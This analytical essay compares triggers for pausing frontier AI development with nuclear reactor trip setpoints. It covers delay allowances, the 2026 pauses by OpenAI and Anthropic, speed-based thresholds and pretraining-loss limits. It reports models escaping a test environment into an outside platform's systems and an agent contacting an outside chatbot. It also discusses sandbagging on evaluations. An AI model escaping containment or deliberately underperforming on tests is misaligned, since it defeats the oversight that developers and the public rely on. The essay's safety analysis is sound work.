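| Wait for the next evaluation | 60 days | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Elicitation | 10 days | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Analysis | 14 days | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Decision | 7 days | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Halt | 35 seconds | Less than 0.0001 | Less than 0.0001 |
| Total | 91 days | 4.1 | 10.9 |

With these totals as the allowance, the trigger has to be at 195.9 in the slower period and at 189.1 in the faster one.

If a developer sets the trigger at 195.9 and progress then speeds up, the allowance of 4.1 points lasts only about 34 days before the index reaches 200. At that point, the developer either has not analysed the results or has not yet run the next evaluation. The work stops 57 days after the index reaches 200, when the score is 206.8.

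Testing more often would help most in this example. Running evaluations every 30 days instead of every 60 would save 3.6 points at the faster rate, more than the developer would save by making elicitation, analysis and the decision each take half as long.

Measurement error needs a separate allowance, as it does in a reactor. If the index is accurate to within 3 points, the trigger at the faster rate falls from 189.1 to 186.1. Incomplete elicitation always makes the score too low, so developers should add the allowance for it in full, as is done for delay in a reactor setpoint. If better tools would raise the score by 5 points, the trigger falls further, to 181.1. The two error allowances then total 8 points, nearly three-quarters of the allowance for delay.

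A trigger that calls for safeguards instead of a pause adds another delay, the time it takes to build them. The response time of a reactor's emergency pump similarly includes the time its diesel generator takes to start. If the safeguards took six weeks to build and training continued meanwhile, the index would rise by another 5.0 points at the faster rate. If they took four months, it would rise by 14.5 points, more than during all the other steps together. When safeguards take that long, a developer has to start building them well before the trigger is reached or stop training until they are ready.

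The example assumes the index rises at a constant rate. If AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, that rate could increase during the delay. Multiplying the starting rate by the delay would then give too small an allowance, as it does for a reactor on a short period.

### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, but never all of it:

| Measure | Length | Work affected |
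|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least 6 weeks | Pretraining of its next model |
| Anthropic's experimental waiting period | 14 days per model | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones |

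The August pause followed the discovery that OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold. The September pause followed the agent's contact with the outside chatbot. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) confirms that training resumed on 1 October.

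Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

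According to public accounts, none of these measures followed automatically from a score passing a published level, so they resemble an operator manually tripping a reactor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place, which he thought were still missing.

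The setpoint should depend on how long OpenAI took to begin the pause and how much the pause then slowed the rise in capability. The eleven days without training correspond to the time a reactor stays shut down after a trip, so they are not part of the response time multiplied by the rate of rise.

Control rods reduce reactivity throughout a reactor's core, but halting one training run stops only part of a company's AI development. Its researchers can go on improving algorithms, preparing data and refining existing models, so the next run starts from a better position.

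Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates this difference using a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where he works. In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If it is roughly right, capability is delayed by only about 5 per cent of the six weeks. On the invented index, capability would normally rise by 5.0 points in six weeks at the faster rate, and the pause would prevent only about 0.3 points of that rise.

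The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it measures only time, not the benefit of training the next AI model with better security and alignment, which was the purpose of the delay. But it shows that a developer cannot assume capability stops rising when a training run stops.

Waiting periods slow the rise more, according to the same forecasts. Lifland expects a 14-day wait, if kept up for as long as AI is rapidly accelerating AI research, to delay the full automation of that research by a median of about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Amodei proposes a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement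 in a model.

A waiting period delays the use of each new model to help build the next, so its effect recurs with each generation. It is more like the limit on how fast a reactor's control rods can be withdrawn than like a trip. It also gives evaluators time to finish their work before a new model starts to speed up research. With the hypothetical delays, a 14-day wait would cover either the analysis or the elicitation, but not both.

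Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes that a self-improving series of Claude models would need six more generations to reach a decisive level, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and even that assumes no useful work continues during the waits.

### No agreed limit or worst case

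Reactor engineers choose a setpoint by subtracting a margin from the analytical limit, but AI developers have no such number to start from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

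The scores cover only what companies had written down before the changes of 2026, and companies may do more than they write down. But a trigger must be in writing to bind anyone, so the gaps are still relevant.

Stelling and colleagues also outline how a developer could derive a limit. The developer would first state the greatest risk it accepts, as a probability and severity of harm. It would then model how a capability could lead to that harm, and use the results to set a measurable capability threshold and the safeguards required for any AI model above it. If it could not provide those safeguards, it would pause. The threshold would include a safety margin in case dangerous abilities appeared unexpectedly.

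This is close to the reactor method, in which analysts work back from damage to the cladding to a pressure or a power. Working back is difficult for AI because nobody can test how a high score on a hacking evaluation leads to damage to society, whereas General Electric could test full-size fuel bundles.

The limit would also change, unlike a coolant system's design pressure, which stays the same for years. A capability that is dangerous with weak safeguards may be acceptable with strong ones. OpenAI responded to Astra's Critical rating by requiring stronger safeguards rather than abandoning the model. Attackers can also find new ways to use a model after its release, which lowers the limit even though the model has not changed.

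AI triggers also lack a known worst case to design for. Reactor designers can bound the fastest rise in power because they control the speed and strength of the rods. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that progress in AI may be discontinuous, so that risks emerge with little warning. If capability jumped between one evaluation and the next, the position of the trigger would hardly matter, just as the position of the setpoint hardly matters in a rod ejection. OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as an aspiration, and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

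### When a model recognises the test

A capable model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Reactors don't have this problem with coolant pressure, which is the same whether or not a technician is checking the transmitter. Stelling and colleagues list sandbagging among the features that set AI apart from older dangerous industries, because it would undermine the risk management itself.

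Sandbagging would be a worse error than any in the reactor's total loop uncertainty. Engineers estimate random errors by repeating a measurement, but a model that holds back every time gets the same low score on every repeat. The error may also grow as the model becomes more capable, making it largest near the limit. In the worst case, the measured score levels off below the trigger while the true capability keeps rising, and no finite allowance is large enough.

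The closest reactor fault is the saturated amplifier at McGuire and Catawba, which calibration at high temperature could reveal. Evaluators can't calibrate their tests in the same way because they have no AI model whose dangerous abilities are already known. They can compare test results with a model's behaviour in ordinary use, as OpenAI did when staff tried its long-running model, but this means using the model before its evaluation is complete.

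### The case for pessimistic assumptions and early triggers

Reactor analysts deal with uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions, such as a stuck control rod. An AI developer could likewise assume the fastest rise in capability recorded in any recent quarter, the longest delay in its own records and a generous allowance for capability that its tests failed to elicit. This trigger would probably be too early, but the developer could explain it, and others could challenge each assumption separately.

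The argument for an early trigger is strongest where the harm is irreversible. Aviation and nuclear power improved partly because people learned from accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that this may not be possible with an AI-enabled biological weapon or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Missing a trigger could then do far more harm than many unnecessary pauses.

The first response can be milder than a full stop. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a low threshold at which technical staff must report a capability to the project's leaders, a substantial buffer, and a higher threshold at which development pauses. She wants the reporting thresholds to be very conservative while the science of evaluation is young. A false alarm at the lower threshold causes little disruption, as with the AP1000's block on rod withdrawal. In the index example, a report at 181 could start more frequent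 evaluations, so the largest delay would already be shorter when the score reached the pause threshold.

A pessimistic calculation can also give a trigger below the present level of capability. If the best model already scored 185, a trigger of 181.1 would require an immediate pause. Lifland, for different reasons, also recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, and negotiating an international slowdown. He argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years and that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. He would resume research and development only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

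However, the next rise may be faster than any observed so far. AI developers could enforce a limit on the rate of rise, as a reactor's rod drives do, for example with waiting periods or caps on the computing power used for AI research. Lifland prefers such caps to blocking models at capability thresholds. If a rule held progress to 16.4 points a year, the 4.1-point allowance would be enough as long as the delay was no more than three months.

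### The case against early triggers

An early trigger produces more false stops, which can reduce a company's lead over its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that six weeks is "very substantial" in this race. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company with a three-month lead stopped twice for six weeks because of false alarms, and its research stopped too, it would lose nearly all of that lead.

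Amodei considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would have to wait longer for its benefits. He does want progress to slow, and argued in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that this would give risk prevention time to keep up. He has also said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

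A company that expects others to continue if it pauses has a reason to set its trigger high or word it vaguely. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve policies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause, and that several measured risk relative to competitors. Plant operators have no such discretion once enough channels have passed the setpoint. Vague wording avoids some false stops, but it makes the delay impossible to calculate, since nobody knows how long the discussion will last or whether it will end in a pause.

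Better safeguards could make some pauses unnecessary. Axios reported that, after OpenAI's pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. That was Anthropic's own judgement, and three months later it delayed its next model to meet a higher standard of alignment and security. Detection also adds to costs, with OpenAI's new monitoring raising the computing cost of the work it covers by about 20 per cent.

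Outsiders also find it hard to tell what a company gives up when it announces a pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that such a public claim, if false, would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

The last objection is that an early trigger may gain little time. Lowering the trigger by 4.1 points brings the pause forward by three months when the index rises at 16.4 points a year, but by only 34 days at 43.6. Lowering a reactor setpoint also gains less time when the period is short. Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days supports this objection less than it seems to, because it concerns a delay to one stage of training while research continued, which an earlier start would not have changed. A trigger that also stopped research at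 every leading developer could gain nearly the full length of the pause.

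## Can an AI trigger respond to the speed of progress itself?

Three leading AI companies already have triggers that respond to the speed of AI progress instead of its level. Like a reactor's rate trip, such a trigger can act on a fast rise while the level is still low. It also works without an agreed danger level, which AI developers don't have. But it never fires on a slow rise, however high the level gets, and measuring the speed takes months.

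### What the companies have written

All three triggers concern automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the companies' wording in July 2026:

| Policy | Speed that crosses the threshold | Baseline | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | Twice the baseline rate of progress, observed or expected | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | Two years' progress in one year |
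| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | A new generation of models in one-fifth of the time | 2024 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Progress "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated |

OpenAI was rewriting its framework the following month, so its threshold may have changed since. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks. That implies the same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 speed.

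Anthropic measures a doubling in the speed of progress by results. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the speed would mean fitting two years of that growth into one, an 81-fold increase. Researchers who became twice as productive might still fall short of that, because doubling the work doesn't necessarily double the progress.

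Anthropic also requires that automated research plausibly account for much of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power, so someone has to judge the cause as well as measure the speed. The wording does allow an early response, because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Google DeepMind gives no number, so two careful evaluators could look at the same data and disagree about whether progress had crossed its threshold.

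### A common rule

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum threshold that outsiders could check. They began by showing that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress. Let r₀ be the baseline speed in points per year on some capability index. A year at 2r₀ brings r₀ more points than the baseline would. At 5r₀, m months bring an extra

4 × r₀ × m/12

The two are equal when m is 3, which is a fair reading of "several months".

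This assumes both companies use the same baseline speed. OpenAI's baseline is 2024, while Anthropic's policy, up to version 3.0, used 2018 to 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best score on its capability index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. If the 2024 speed was, say, 1.5 times the 2018 to 2024 average, OpenAI's threshold would be 7.5 times that average, and three months at that speed would bring about 1.6 times as much extra progress as Anthropic's doubled year.

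Anterola and colleagues proposed that a company crosses the common threshold when its models improve at least five times faster than the baseline for at least three months. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Evaluators can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. The speed is

(new model's score − earlier model's score) / time between their releases

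Both models must come from the same company and be at least three months apart. If the company releases models more often than that, evaluators skip the latest ones and compare with an older model.

The proposal follows OpenAI's wording because a model needs more advanced abilities to cross OpenAI's threshold than Anthropic's. A company that has accepted the earlier trigger should not object to the later one as a shared minimum, and can keep its own stricter rule.

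### The Claude Mythos Preview calculation

Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic published a technical report, called a system card, on 7 April 2026. The table shows their three comparisons:

| Earlier model and score | Later model and score | Days apart | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, 122 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 (the baseline) |
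| Claude Opus 4.5, 145 | Claude Mythos Preview, 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 152 | Claude Mythos Preview, 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

The first two speeds are the slower and faster rates in the earlier index example. Mythos did not cross the threshold. The comparison with Opus 4.6 covers too short a time to count, and it also falls short of five. To cross the threshold over the 134 days, Mythos would have had to gain 30 points and score 175.

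Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart in the system card, so the figures are approximate. If each score could be off by one point, the ratio of 2.66 could be between 2.1 and 3.4, and the ratio of 3.29 between 2.3 and 4.6. The conclusion holds across both ranges. However, the baseline depends on only two models, and Anthropic uses its own selection of benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

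Mythos exceeded twice the baseline speed, but only over 134 days. In that time Anthropic's models gained 10 points more than they would have at the baseline speed. A full year at double speed would bring 16.4 extra points, which would take about seven months at the Mythos pace.

### What the three-month minimum costs

Requiring three months between models suppresses noise but adds delay, as the lag in a reactor's rate circuit does. If progress runs at exactly five times the baseline, the index rises by 15 months' worth of normal progress before the rule can fire, or 20.5 points with Anthropic's baseline. A faster surge can cross the threshold in less time if the company has an older model to compare with, but the gain still has to reach 20.5 points. The required gain is larger when releases are further apart, which is why the threshold for Mythos was 30 points.

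A shorter minimum would reduce this delay but make errors in the scores matter more. The next table assumes that each score is accurate to within one point, so the measured gain can be wrong by up to two points.

| Minimum time between models | Largest error in the speed, as a multiple of baseline | Normal progress that passes before the rule can fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6.4 | 5 weeks |
| 1 month | 1.5 | 5 months |
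| 3 months | 0.5 | 15 months |
| 6 months | 0.2 | 30 months |

With a minimum of one week, measurement error alone could trigger the rule. A one-month minimum would prevent this, because normal progress would appear to be at most 2.5 times the baseline. The case for waiting three months depends more on uneven model releases. A large model can follow a smaller one within weeks, and the difference in size would then look like a surge in progress.

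A larger weakness is that the rule doesn't respond to any speed below five times the baseline. At four times the baseline, the index would gain 65 points in a year, equal to four years of normal progress, without setting off the trigger. Reactor trips based only on rate have the same problem, so reactors also have trips based on the level of the measured quantity.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is backward-looking. A model's gain in ability comes before the model can help with research, so the next gain will probably come faster. They therefore call the threshold conservative, meaning that a company that crosses it has very probably accelerated. In reactor engineering, the word means almost the opposite, because a conservative setpoint trips too early rather than too late. A late threshold can serve as a minimum that every company accepts, but an earlier one is still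 needed.

Companies could also hide a crossing by delaying a release. Suppose Anthropic had finished a model that scored 175 by 7 April but didn't release it for another two months. Averaged over 195 days, the gain would be only 3.4 times the baseline, and Anthropic's staff could use the model during the delay to build its successor. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the day a model becomes available inside the company. Companies don't always publish that date, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may have to check it.

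### Choosing the baseline

The baseline has to come from a fixed period. Suppose progress speeds up by half every year. It passes five times its starting speed after about four years, but it is always only 1.5 times as fast as it was a year earlier, so a trigger set at five times the previous year's speed would never fire. Like a baseline that moves each year, the variable setpoint at Palo Verde followed a slow rise, but it had a ceiling of 110 per cent.

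A fixed baseline period can still affect companies differently. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. A 2024 baseline therefore includes part of OpenAI's acceleration but none of Anthropic's, which makes the same multiple of the baseline harder for OpenAI to reach.

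The writer suspects that Anthropic's acceleration had the same cause as OpenAI's but came later. If so, the acceleration would not meet Anthropic's condition about automated research. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power or scores on AI research tasks have also jumped, but argue that faster progress can justify more safety measures whatever its cause.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the test. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but none in the fourth, which is based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting.

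### Has Anthropic doubled its speed?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 investigating how fast its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

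Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so the data are not precise enough to show whether the company has crossed it. The whole range is below the higher threshold of 5, so that one has clearly not been crossed. The higher threshold is easier to judge, but it gives a later warning, which may be too late.

The same scores may also include a one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of online comments, fits them quite well with a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier speed. After a jump alone, a trigger's allowance for delay can stay the same because progress during the delay is no faster than before, but a lasting acceleration uses up that allowance sooner.

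METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. These findings support the view that automated research has contributed, although METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

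*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

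Outsiders cannot repeat most of this work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anyone can repeat the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, but it uses only published scores and so misses what a company's unreleased models can do.

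### The same rule with a different measure

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

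In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would in more than five years at the old rate.

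The five-times rule would have fired if evaluators had applied it to these fitted lines. Yet the capability indices show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, is that models differ in how well they use a long output. A model can improve at predicting single tokens without improving equally at tasks that require many of them, or the reverse.

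The factor of seven is also large because the old speed was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over that time, OpenAI's progress came mostly from training after pretraining. The online commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements within a few months, which would make the new speed a temporary catch-up.

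More data points over the next year should help decide between the two explanations, because an acceleration driven by AI research would continue past the point where a catch-up would end. But a trigger has to act before then, and even a temporary rise can use up the margin to a danger level. Since the recent fall in loss may be a catch-up, choosing a baseline period of steady improvement is a better response than ignoring the fall.

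The measurement itself is in doubt. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the graph may not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, because OpenAI says its test sample is small.

### The dispute over a limit on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a huge body of text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and pass each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and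 monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

This trigger would act on the level, and the recent acceleration shows how much the margin it needs depends on the speed of progress. Crossing the window from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the old speed and 47 days at the new one. If the limit were 0.70 and a developer needed three months to stop, the developer would have to act at about 0.706 at the old speed but at 0.739 at the new one.

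Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so limiting it would encourage companies to rely more on that stage of training, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the time to find better ways to train models.

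The evidence supports the objection that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A trigger based on loss alone, whether it tracks the level or the rate of change, would have missed that 22-point difference.

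Other critics object that companies could game a limit on loss. This objection is harder to assess. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero could still be very capable, but its perplexity on normal text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones or struggle to decide what counts as cheating. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game, though developers could easily distort this one if they tried.

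Comparing companies is difficult too. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which makes their loss per token look lower. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies also use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set. A trigger on speed would avoid part of the problem, because each company would compare its present speed with its own earlier speed. The units then cancel, as long as the company keeps the same test data and the same way of dividing text.

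Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would help but that other ways to slow AI progress would work better. They think existing pretrained models could plausibly already become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Like Kaplan, they warn that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, and they add that companies could then catch up quickly once it ended. Pachocki had acknowledged that the measure doesn't cover advances outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If models approached the lowest possible loss, it would fall more slowly even if their abilities kept growing, and a trigger based on how fast it falls might never fire.

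### Level, speed or both

A third kind of trigger combines the level and the speed, as a lead-lag circuit does in a reactor. For a three-month delay, a simple version adds the last three months' gain to the current score and fires when the total reaches the danger level.

The next table compares the three kinds, using the invented danger level of 200 from earlier. The index is at 150 when progress changes to the speed shown. Work stops three months after the trigger fires, and each entry gives the score at that point.

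| Speed, points per year | Level trigger at 189.1 | Five-times speed trigger | Combined trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4 | 193 | Never fires | 200 |
| 43.6 | 200 | Never fires | 200 |
| 81.8 | 210 | 191 | 200 |

The level trigger works well only at the speed of progress its designers assumed. It stops the work about five months earlier than necessary at the slowest speed and too late at the fastest.

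The speed trigger does well in the last row only because the acceleration began at 150. At five times the baseline, the trigger always stops the work 41 points after the acceleration begins. Half of those points are gained before it fires and half during the delay. If the acceleration began at 170, the work would stop at 211.

The combined trigger stops the work at the danger level in every row, but it is more sensitive to errors in the scores. If each score can be wrong by one point, the total can be wrong by three. Measuring the gain over one month and multiplying it by three would detect a change in speed sooner, but the total could then be wrong by seven points. Like a reactor's lead circuit, the trigger also assumes that progress will continue at its present speed. If progress sped up from 43.6 to 81.8 points a year just after the trigger fired, the score would still reach 210.

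The combined trigger also needs a danger level, and nobody has a good way to set one for automated AI research. Anterola and colleagues chose a speed threshold partly because there is no precedent for modeling the harm such research could do. For hacking and biological weapons, they recommend working from expected harm instead.

If a developer does have a danger level, it can correct its level trigger when the speed of progress changes. In the invented example, the trigger is set at 195.9 for a speed of 16.4 points a year. If the speed doubled, the developer would have to lower the trigger to 191.8.
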